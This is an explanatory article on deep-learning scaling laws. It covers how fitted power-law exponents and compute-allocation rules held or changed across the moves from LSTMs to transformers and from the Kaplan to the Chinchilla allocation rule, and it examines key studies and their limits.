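# Which regularities of deep learning survived its changes of architecture and training method

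## What a regularity is and what it means for one to survive

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nobody can yet calculate from first principles how good a larger or longer-trained network will be. Instead, researchers train a series of small networks, plot the error against the size of the training run, fit a curve and extend it to runs that may be thousands of times larger. A regularity is a quantitative pattern of this kind, which researchers find by measurement rather than derive from theory, and use to predict results outside the range they measured.

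An early broad demonstration came from Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of the same data. In all four fields the error fell along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Existing theory mostly predicted slopes of −0.5 or −1, but the measured slopes were usually between −0.07 and −0.35. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), no framework can yet robustly predict the slopes in advance from the data and the architecture.

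The lack of a theory matters most when methods change. Researchers can check whether a new method meets the assumptions of a law derived from theory, but if they have only a curve fitted to past training runs, they must train another series of networks to find out whether it still holds. Developers have replaced their dominant method three times since 2017.

### Training, loss and FLOP

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, a program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Pretraining is the stage of training that uses a very large, general body of text.

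The loss measures a model's error. For language models, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, usually in text held out from training. A loss of 3.4 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 30.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to count it. For each token, the forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments to the parameters, takes about twice as many. Training a model of N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. By this count, training Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion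 parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

### The three changes of method

A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size summary from each step to the next. The leading version was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which adds gates, small learned switches that control what the summary keeps. A transformer has no running summary. Its attention mechanism gives every position in the text direct access to all earlier positions and weights them by relevance. The change from recurrent networks to transformers began in June 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer design.

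A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts is a sparse model in which part of each layer is split into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters and its active parameters (those that process a given token), and only the active ones use compute. The idea is decades old, but January 2021, when Google researchers published the Switch Transformer, is a convenient date for the change from dense to sparse language models.

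Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks begins after pretraining. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics exercises or code with tests, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Inference compute is the compute used when a trained model answers. It grows when the model writes a longer chain of reasoning first, or makes several attempts from which a procedure selects one. OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024 marks the shift of compute from pretraining towards both uses. They arrived together in the same models, but each needs its own law because reinforcement learning uses compute before release, while inference uses it for every answer.

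### The standard law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error or score from its size, its training data or its compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the basic version as a power law plus a constant:

L = E + A / C^a

L is the loss and C is the compute used in the run; researchers also fit the same formula with the number of parameters or training tokens in place of compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the run is, because even a perfect predictor could not predict text with certainty. The coefficient A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent a sets how fast the reducible loss, L − E, falls as compute grows. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −a.

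If the exponent is 0.09, a tenfold increase in compute divides the reducible loss by 10^0.09, or about 1.23, which is a 19% reduction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) fitted an irreducible loss of 1.9 for a sample of web text. With that value, a model whose total loss is 3.4 has a reducible loss of 1.5. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss to 1.22 and the total to 3.12, so the typical probability of the correct token rises from about 1 in 30 to about 1 in 23. Another tenfold increase lowers the total loss to 2.89. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.09), or about 2,200, times the compute.

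The fitted exponent depends on whether the fit includes the irreducible term E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports fits to six models from Pythia, an openly published family of language models, with and without E, and the two exponents differed by nearly a factor of two. Kaplan and colleagues left E out in 2020 because their curves showed no sign of flattening. The exponent also depends on the data and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Gundlach and colleagues obtained a compute exponent of 0.093 for transformers, against 0.154 in the work that introduced Chinchilla, and they note that both the data and the tokenizer differed. A gap between two published exponents is therefore weak evidence about architecture unless the same team fitted both in the same way.

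The formula also covers only part of the curve. Hestness and colleagues describe a region of very little data where networks do no better than guessing, a middle region where the power law holds, and a final region where the error flattens near its minimum.

### Levels of survival

A change of method can preserve one part of a regularity and break another, so it helps to distinguish five levels. The first is the functional form, which is the shape of the formula regardless of the numbers in it. The power law plus a constant has held across many designs, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. Gundlach and colleagues cite 2022 work by Sorscher and others in which the error fell exponentially with data, faster than any power law, once the researchers had a good enough rule for discarding uninformative examples.

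When the exponent also survives, the new curve runs parallel to the old one on logarithmic axes. Hestness and colleagues found this in word prediction, where LSTMs of two depths and a recurrent network of a different design all had data exponents within about 1% of 0.0656. They concluded that better architectures lower the curve without making it steeper.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose a much stronger hypothesis, that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models and that architecture and data change only the coefficients. In their account the reducible loss has three parts. The first falls as the inverse cube root of training time because of the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. The second falls in inverse proportion to the network's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each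 token), and the third in inverse proportion to its depth (the number of layers). The parameter count N grows as width squared times depth, so with the best choice of width and depth, the second and third parts together fall as N^(−1/3). With the best split of compute C between parameters and training data D, N and D each grow as the square root of C, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

With these exponents set in advance, the formula fits published losses from three model families well. All three are transformers, however, and the depth mechanism depends on how transformer layers average out each other's errors, so the hypothesis gives less reason to expect the same exponents in other architectures. The exponent of one sixth is also well above the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small transformers, though Liu and Gore claim their formula only for large, well-trained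 models.

A new method may lower only the coefficient, which moves the curve down without changing its steepness. With an exponent of 0.09, a coefficient 5% lower is worth about 1.8 times the compute at every scale. This is the method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. As long as the gain is constant, developers can measure it on cheap small runs and apply it to expensive large ones. If the exponent changes too, the gain depends on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, illustrates this with an imagined method that cuts compute by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP.

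The allocation rule is the rule for dividing a compute budget, for example between model size and training tokens. It follows from a version of the standard law with a separate term for each, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) writes out:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Minimising this loss at a fixed budget C = 6ND gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a best number of tokens that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. The rule depends on the ratio of the two exponents, so a modest error in either one pushes every later training run towards models that are too large or too small. The rule can change while the architecture stays the same. For the compute used to train Gopher, an earlier dense model, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) recommended a model a quarter of the size, trained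 on four times as many tokens.

Trends over calendar time are a different sort of regularity because they contain no compute term. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. Such a trend combines the effects of inventions, spending and the underlying scaling laws. If training budgets grow 4.1 times a year, a rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, an exponent of 0.09 lowers the reducible loss by about 12% a year. If spending stopped growing, that yearly decline would end, but the law would still hold. One new method with a steeper exponent can also sustain an apparent efficiency trend for years without further invention, because its advantage over the old method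 widens as budgets grow.

### The same form with a different exponent

Gundlach and colleagues fitted the standard formula to LSTMs and to transformers under matched conditions. The formula fit both closely, but the exponent was 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the transformers.

To illustrate such a difference with rounded numbers, suppose two methods have the same reducible loss at 10^16 FLOP, but the first has an exponent of 0.07 and the second 0.09. At 10^17 FLOP the first method's reducible loss is 5% higher, a gap that careless tuning of either method could produce or hide. At 10^22 FLOP it is 32% higher, and the first method would need about 50 times as much compute to match the second. A forecast that applied the old method's exponent to the new one would therefore be nearly right within the measured range but badly wrong at the scale that matters commercially.

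Measuring the new exponent on small runs helps, but extrapolation magnifies measurement errors. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) treats the fit as a linear regression on logarithms and calculates how an error in one run affects the forecast. The effect grows as either the run or the forecast moves further from the centre of the measured range. For five runs spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP, with the irreducible loss known, a 1% error in the reducible loss of the largest run shifts the forecast at 10^22 FLOP by 4.6%.

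Gundlach and colleagues estimated that by 2023, at a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, better methods had made training 3,360 times more efficient than it was with LSTMs. To test how much this extrapolation depended on the exponents, they varied the difference between the two curves' exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the same formula and holding the curves to the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP. The estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

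An extrapolation test checks a fitted law on runs larger than those used to fit it. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, recommend leaving some scales out of the fit and repeating runs with different random starting points, then checking whether the measurements drift systematically from the fitted curve before committing a larger budget.

### Re-measurement lag

The re-measurement lag is the time after a new method appears during which forecasters have to work with numbers from the old one. It starts with the method's first strong public result and has two end points: the publication of the method's first scaling law and, where one proves necessary, the publication of a correction to that law. Both dates matter because a published law can mislead forecasters as much as the lack of one. For transformers, Kaplan and colleagues published the first scaling law for language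 in January 2020, but a corrected rule for allocating compute came only in March 2022.

Choosing the start and end of the interval takes judgement. Sparse models existed well before January 2021, and an earlier starting date makes the lag longer. A correction may also affect only one level of a regularity. The 2022 correction changed the division between parameters and tokens but kept a power law in compute. Some lags have no end date yet. As of August 2026, Forethought knew of no work on reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that gives a clean function from training compute to compute-equivalent gain, comparable to what researchers have for pretraining loss.

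## From recurrent networks to transformers, 2017 to 2026

Hestness and colleagues posted their study in December 2017, six months after the transformer was introduced, but they tested no transformers. Their language models were LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, a related design that runs several processing steps per token. The study records what researchers knew about scaling just before the switch to transformers. Hestness and colleagues also made a claim about architecture that later researchers have disputed.

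### The recurrent baseline

The researchers used much the same procedure in all four fields. They took a leading model and a large training set, shuffled the data and cut it into subsets that roughly doubled in size across two to three orders of magnitude. They scored every run on one fixed validation set. For each subset they searched for the model size with the lowest error, because a model too small for its data flattens the learning curve however informative the data are. The study took about 50 years of GPU time.

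The search over model sizes has a large effect on the exponent. Two fixed-size LSTM translation models, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, gave data exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 when the fit included a constant for the error at which each model ran out of capacity. Picking the best size for every subset of the data lowered the exponent to 0.128. The same procedure gave exponents of about 0.066 for predicting words, 0.094 for predicting characters and 0.30 for speech recognition. In image classification the exponent was 0.31 if only the model's first guess counted and 0.49 if the right answer could be anywhere in its first five.

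Within one field, though, the exponent hardly changed when the architecture did. Besides the word models, two speech recognisers with very different encoders and decoders had the same exponent, 0.299, to within 0.7%. Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments, lowered the curve for character prediction by about 5% but barely changed its exponent (0.0936 against 0.0954). Hestness and colleagues concluded from these matches that better architectures lower the curve without making it steeper. They suggested that developers could therefore compare designs on small datasets and expect the best one to keep its lead on large ones.

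The evidence supported a narrower conclusion. The largest word and character models drifted above the straight line, which the researchers attributed to poor tuning. Larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap, which supported this explanation, but a real change of slope would look the same at first.

The exponents also describe scaling with data rather than compute. The size of the best two-layer LSTM grew roughly as the 0.69 power of the data, so the compute for one pass over the data grew as the 1.69 power. A data exponent of 0.0656 therefore corresponds to a compute exponent of about 0.039. The best four-layer LSTM grew faster, as the 0.78 power, so the same data exponent corresponds to a compute exponent of about 0.037. The difference is small, but two architectures with exactly the same data exponent can still diverge as compute grows.

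Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) extended the formula to a transformer in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They modeled the error as the sum of a constant, a power law in model size and a power law in the amount of data, and fitted this to six image datasets and three text datasets. They used an LSTM for the two smaller text datasets, and for the largest, WikiText-103, they used Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps a memory of the preceding passage.

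They then tested extrapolation by fitting the formula to small configurations, with models up to a sixteenth of full size and up to an eighth of the data, and predicting the errors at larger scales. On WikiText-103 and on the image collection ImageNet, the predictions were off by less than 5% on average. The functional form therefore also held for a transformer. The LSTM and the transformer were trained on different texts, so the study does not compare their exponents.

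### The first transformer laws

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for transformer language models, based on models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a separate law for each resource, measured when that resource alone limited the result:

L = (N_c / N)^0.076 for parameters

L = (D_c / D)^0.095 for training tokens

L = (C_c / C)^0.050 for compute

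N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants that depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. By the first law, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. By the third, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The laws held over six orders of magnitude in parameters, more than two in data and eight in compute. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. From the same fits the researchers derived a rule for allocating compute, which put most new compute into larger models. Later work replaced this rule.

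Much of the apparent gap between the compute exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues reported and the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues later measured for transformers arises because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss without separating out the irreducible loss. If the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.093 and the irreducible loss is 1.9, the total loss falls with a local exponent of 0.049 when it is 4.0 and 0.034 when it is 3.0.

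Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text, in the same 1,024-token passages, and compared their loss at each position with that of transformers with the same number of parameters. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones.

The LSTM may fall behind on long text because it rewrites a fixed-size summary of the text so far at every step. A detail from 800 tokens back must survive 800 updates, whereas attention reaches it directly. Near the start of a passage there is little to remember, so the two designs face nearly the same task. The LSTM's deficit therefore depends on the length of the text, and comparisons on short passages will tend to favour the LSTM.

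Because the comparison was by parameters, it left open whether the LSTM's curve was merely higher or also flatter when plotted against compute. The same researchers found that Universal Transformers, which reuse one set of parameters across layers, performed slightly better than standard transformers at equal parameter count. This reuse also means that they use more compute per parameter, so a comparison by compute could rank the two differently.

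### The dispute over the exponent

Evidence for a steeper transformer curve came from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained networks at Amazon on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. The networks predicted the next ten slices of a recording, each a hundredth of a second long, from the sound so far. The two families of networks differed only in the middle part, which was a stack of LSTM layers in one and a stack of transformer layers in the other.

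For each family they plotted loss against compute for models of several sizes and fitted the standard formula to the lower edge of the curves, the best loss at each amount of compute. The same irreducible loss, 0.306, fitted both families, but the exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes 63.5 times the compute for an LSTM and 33.7 times for a transformer. LSTMs did better at small sizes but worse at large ones, so a developer who tested only small models would have picked the worse architecture for large models.

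Droppo and Elibol give no margin of error for either exponent. Their fits to fully trained models put the irreducible loss at 0.316, and they suspect that this and the 0.306 are the same number, measured with limited precision. Changing that constant would change both exponents. Still, the shared constant makes the comparison between families fairer, and it supports reading the irreducible loss as a property of the data rather than of the network.

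Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, reached the opposite conclusion for machine translation. They trained on 500,000 to 512 million pairs of English and German sentences and compared three architectures of about 300 million parameters each. One was a standard transformer with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Another had only a decoder, as in the GPT models. The last was a hybrid that kept the transformer encoder but used an LSTM as its decoder. They fitted this law:

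L = α × (1/D + K)^p

D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, and K represents the limited capacity of a model of fixed size. With little data, 1/D dominates and the loss falls with exponent p. With a lot of data, K dominates and the loss levels off. A single exponent, p = 0.285, fitted all three architectures closely, while α and K differed. The hybrid's α was 2.011 and the transformer's was 1.969, a difference that about 8% more data would offset according to the formula.

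Two features of this result limit what it implies for recurrent networks. First, the hybrid was half transformer, and Bansal and colleagues caution that they do not know whether the finding extends to very different architectures. Second, the fit attributes the difference between the models to K. With unlimited data, the fitted loss levels off at about 0.87 for the transformer and 0.97 for the hybrid, which is 12% worse at a similar parameter count. Removing that difference requires a larger model rather than more data.

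Two architectures can have the same data exponent but different compute exponents if one makes better use of extra parameters. When the standard law has separate terms for parameters and data, with exponents α and β, and compute is split optimally between them, the reducible loss falls with compute with exponent αβ/(α+β). The Chinchilla paper's fit had α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives 0.154. An architecture with the same data exponent but a parameter exponent of 0.24 would have a compute exponent of 0.129. The findings of equal data exponents in translation and unequal compute exponents in speech can therefore both be correct.

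In the same study, a change of data affected the exponent more than any change of architecture did. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the human source sentences with ones that another model had produced by translating German text back into English, the exponent dropped from about 0.27 to about 0.20. It stayed close to 0.28 or 0.30 when they filtered noisy web data or added random errors.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), the widest survey of architectures, again points the other way. The team trained over 100 models at Google, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, across ten architectures. These included convolutional networks, which look at a sliding window of text, and Performer, which approximates attention so that compute grows in proportion to the text length instead of its square. For each architecture, they fitted a straight line to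 loss against compute. The standard transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54. Designs close to it had slopes from 0.43 to 0.50, while convolutional networks had 0.32 and Performer 0.25.

The ranking of architectures also changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size, 2.45 against 2.47. At the largest size its loss was higher, 1.55 against 1.49, although it used more compute.

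These slopes are not the exponents of the standard law, because Tay and colleagues did not subtract an irreducible loss and counted only the compute of a single forward pass. They also trained every model for the same number of steps, so the larger models did not receive the extra data that the best split of compute would give them. Some designs have no obvious way to scale up. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled their largest Switch Transformer poorly, and one of their models got worse on language tasks as it grew. Part of the spread in slopes may therefore reflect how the models were scaled rather than their architectures. The ten designs included no LSTM, so the survey bears on the change from recurrent networks to transformers only by analogy.

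### A matched comparison on text

A direct test requires training both architectures on the same text, tuning each separately, and comparing the best loss each reaches at every amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues first posted such a test in November 2025. They trained three families of language model. The first was a transformer with current components. The second was the same transformer with an older activation function, normalisation of signals between layers, position encoding and learning-rate schedule (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters). The third was an LSTM that followed a strong recipe from 2017.

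All three families used the same web text, the same tokenizer and passages of 128 tokens. Because a poorly chosen learning rate can spoil a comparison, the researchers tuned the rate separately for each family. They tried eight rates in short runs at each of 11 model sizes, then fitted a curve to estimate the best rate for any size.

Each full run continued to 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the amount that the Chinchilla work recommends. This made sure that every model trained past the point where it used compute best. The lower edge of all the training curves in a family then gives the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The researchers subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to that edge from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

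| Model family | Parameters | Exponent | Coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, current components | 1.6 to 29 million | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |
| Transformer, older components | 1.6 to 29 million | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| LSTM, one layer | 1.6 to 20.5 million | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |

R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, with 1 for a perfect fit. The coefficient is the height of the line at a single FLOP, far below any real training run, so the lowest coefficient does not indicate the best model. The LSTM has the lowest of the three, but its flatter line lies above the transformer's at every scale in the experiment.

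The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so nearly a decade of refinements to the components mainly changed the coefficient. This fits Liu and Gore's position that architectural details within the current class of language models change only the coefficients, and it matches what Hestness and colleagues found within recurrent networks. The gap to the LSTM's exponent is 0.026, more than six times the gap between the two transformers.

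The coefficients turn this gap into compute. If R is the reducible loss, a family with coefficient A and exponent a needs compute of

C = (A / R)^(1/a)

For a reducible loss of 3.4, the current transformer needs (86.2 / 3.4)^(1/0.093), or about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP. The LSTM needs (39.7 / 3.4)^(1/0.067), or about 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP, 7 times as much. For a reducible loss of 2.5, they need 3.4 × 10^16 and 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP, a ratio of 25.

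Gundlach and colleagues report ratios of 7.9 and 29. Rounding explains the difference, since an LSTM exponent of 0.06675, which also rounds to 0.067, gives 7.8 and 29. This small change in the exponent moves the ratio by around 15%, which is a reason for caution about longer extrapolations. With the rounded exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute for the transformer and about 31,000 times for the LSTM, so each halving multiplies the LSTM's disadvantage by 18. With the exponents Droppo and Elibol measured in speech, each halving multiplies it by only 1.9. The absolute gap between exponents is similar in the two studies, 0.030 in speech and 0.026 in text, but the same gap makes a much larger difference in compute when both exponents are small.

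The models in this test were weak by practical standards. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the total loss is 5.3, and the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200. At a reducible loss of 2.5, the probability is about 1 in 80. The figure of 7.9 comes from the fitted lines, but reading the gap directly off individual training curves gives 5.9.

The researchers also tested whether the savings from separate improvements multiply. They measured how much compute each later component saves when it alone is changed. For the four components that separate the two transformers, the product of these savings is 3.55, but changing all four together reduced compute by a factor of only 1.33. From the LSTM to the current transformer, the product is 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Multiplying gains from separate experiments, a common way to estimate progress, can therefore overstate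 the total by more than a factor of two.

### Extrapolation to 2023 budgets

The estimate that training had become 3,360 times more efficient by 2023 than with LSTMs comes from extending these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues divide it into three factors. Moving from the LSTM to an early transformer under the 2020 allocation rule contributes a factor of 352, and the corrected rule of 2022 contributes 3.7. The remaining factor of about 2.6 covers gains that do not grow with scale. Most of it is the saving from sparse models, which is estimated from other studies.

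Based on the published coefficients, the transformer with older components would reach a reducible loss of about 0.81 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. An LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to reach the same loss, close to the paper's figure of 1,309 for the product of the first two factors.

The answer also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. If the LSTM had 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its reducible loss would be about 1.31, and the same transformer could match that with about 230 times less compute. Both numbers follow from the same two lines, so an estimate that doesn't specify which model's compute is fixed can be off by a factor of six in this case.

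Gundlach and colleagues got the range from 485 to 35,860 by changing the exponent gap by 25% with the curves pinned at 10^16 FLOP. When they made the same change with the coefficient held fixed, which in effect pins the line at 1 FLOP, the estimate ran from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more informative, because moving the exponent with a fixed coefficient also moves the curve away from the losses the researchers measured. Even the narrower range covers a factor of 74. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but the researchers expect more uncertainty to come from tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the dataset.

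The experiment's most serious limit is its small scale. By the usual count of six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The fit covers little more than one order of magnitude of compute, and the forecast extends it by nearly five more. The estimated gain from the change of architecture is about 77 times at the amounts of compute typical of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP, so the extrapolation looks plausible, if somewhat high, over the first part of its range.

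Another concern is that the LSTM had only one layer, so it could grow only in width, whereas the transformers grew in both width and depth. Liu and Gore attribute part of a transformer's reducible loss to limited depth. If recurrent networks have a similar term, a one-layer LSTM's loss would flatten out early and the fit would give a smaller exponent. The LSTM's lower R² is compatible with a curve that isn't quite straight.

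However, the researchers also trained two-layer LSTMs and found them worse at every size, with a lower exponent. Droppo and Elibol's speech study is stronger evidence, because they increased the depth of their LSTMs along with the width and the LSTM exponent was still lower.

The handling of context could bias the result in either direction. Passages of 128 tokens hide much of the transformer's advantage, since Kaplan and colleagues found that the LSTM fell behind on the later tokens of 1,024-token passages. But Gundlach and colleagues followed older practice and cut off the LSTM's training signal after 32 tokens, so training did not directly reward it for carrying information further. A larger LSTM might have made use of a longer signal.

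The transformer result has outside support that the LSTM result lacks. A 2024 study by Porian and others, using the same tokenizer and similar data, found transformer exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and accept that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's curve.

Their own trouble with stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler optimizer, shows how much settings can matter. They could hardly train transformers with it at larger batch sizes, although other researchers had recently shown that the right settings nearly close its gap to the modern optimizer. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has spent comparable effort on LSTMs. Results from two fields support the finding that the transformer's line is steeper, but the size of the difference in text rests mainly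 on one set of small experiments.

### Modern recurrent and state-space models

If recurrence itself caused the lower exponent, newer recurrent designs should show it too. If the cause was the LSTM's weaknesses, or the settings researchers used for it, a better design might scale as well as a transformer. Two families have revived the running summary. State-space models such as Mamba update a fixed-size state with simple, mostly linear arithmetic that computers can process in parallel. The xLSTM redesigns the LSTM with new gates and a larger memory. For both, the compute per token stays constant as the text gets longer, while standard attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

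*LLMs on the Line* (2025) studies loss-to-loss scaling, the relation between a model's loss on one body of text and its loss on another. It includes Mamba models with 69 million to 420 million parameters, trained from scratch alongside Llama-style transformers. Pretraining data had by far the largest effect on the relation.

Architectures that share a loss-to-loss law can still differ in how fast their losses fall with compute. Suppose that the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent a on one text and b on another. Plotted against each other on logarithmic axes, the two losses form a straight line with slope b/a. An architecture that lowered both exponents by the same proportion would leave this slope unchanged.

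*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTMs reach a lower training loss than transformers for the same compute, and that their advantage grows with the length of the context. The advantage grows because transformers spend more compute on attention as the context gets longer. The LSTMs of 2020, by contrast, were weak in the later part of the context.

On exponents, the study finds consistent power laws in the overtraining regime, where a model trains on more tokens than would make the best use of compute. Developers often overtrain on purpose, because a smaller model with extra training costs less to run. The finding gives some support to the idea that a recurrent network can scale as steadily as a transformer. But it covers a narrower case than Gundlach and colleagues measured, since they fitted the lowest loss each architecture could reach for a given amount of compute.

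The study also reports that the same relationship between performance and model size holds for compute-optimal transformers and xLSTMs. For a given compute budget, the optimal xLSTM is larger than the optimal transformer, and its size barely changes with context length.

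## Dividing compute between model size and data, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2022 most leading language models were dense transformers of similar design, but the rule for sizing them was replaced. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller model on more, because halving the parameters allows twice as many tokens. New measurements alone overturned the 2020 rule, so it is a useful comparison for laws that broke when the method changed.

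### Two rules for one budget

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many tokens. They concluded that it was most efficient to train very large models and stop long before the loss levelled off. Developers moved in that direction. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, Gopher had 280 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens.

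Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the opposing rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022). In their most direct experiment, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For each budget they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, each on just enough tokens to use up the budget. At 10^21 FLOP, a model with 1 billion parameters gets about 167 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters gets about 17 billion tokens.

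At a fixed compute budget, the final loss falls and then rises as model size increases. The smallest models have too little capacity to make full use of their data, and the largest are trained on too few tokens to fit their parameters well. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its minimum as the best model size. They then fitted a power law through these minima and found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49 and the number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.51.

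Two other methods gave similar exponents. The lower edge of all the training curves gave 0.50 for both parameters and tokens, and a fit of the standard law with separate terms for each gave 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens. The new rule was therefore to grow parameters and tokens in equal proportion, which in practice comes to about 20 tokens per parameter.

To test the rule, the team trained Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter, using about the same compute as Gopher, which had about one. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of 62 varied tasks, the averages were 65.1% and 54.4%. Chinchilla also had a slightly different optimizer and data mix, but the gaps are large. The comparison is good evidence that one token per parameter was too few at this scale, but with only two runs it is much weaker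 evidence that 20 was exactly right.

### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their result differed from that of Kaplan and colleagues because of the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had trained its models on one long schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate to zero, and had used the loss partway through as the result for smaller budgets. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was higher than a run planned for the smaller budget would have reached. The effect is real, but two studies from June 2024 found that it explains little of the difference.

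Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first reproduced the 2020 result and then removed its suspected flaws one at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. The exponent for the best model size fell towards 0.5 in steps:

| Setup | RefinedWeb text | OpenWebText2 text |
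|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Output layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each budget | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Batch size and optimizer tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because the raw exponent in the 2020 study was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues then adjusted it for batch size to get 0.73.

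The output layer turns the network's last internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the model grows much faster. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors) out of the parameter count because this gave cleaner curves, and they left the output layer's arithmetic out of their compute estimates. According to Porian and colleagues, the omission understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore seemed to need far less compute than they did. This made them look like the best choice when compute was limited, and the best model size appeared to rise steeply as compute increased.

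The warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, this was at least as long as an entire efficient training run, so they needed extra tokens to get past it. Once compute budgets were large enough, the best number of tokens grew only slowly, and most of the extra compute went into model size. Porian and colleagues instead used a warm-up of as many tokens as the model has parameters.

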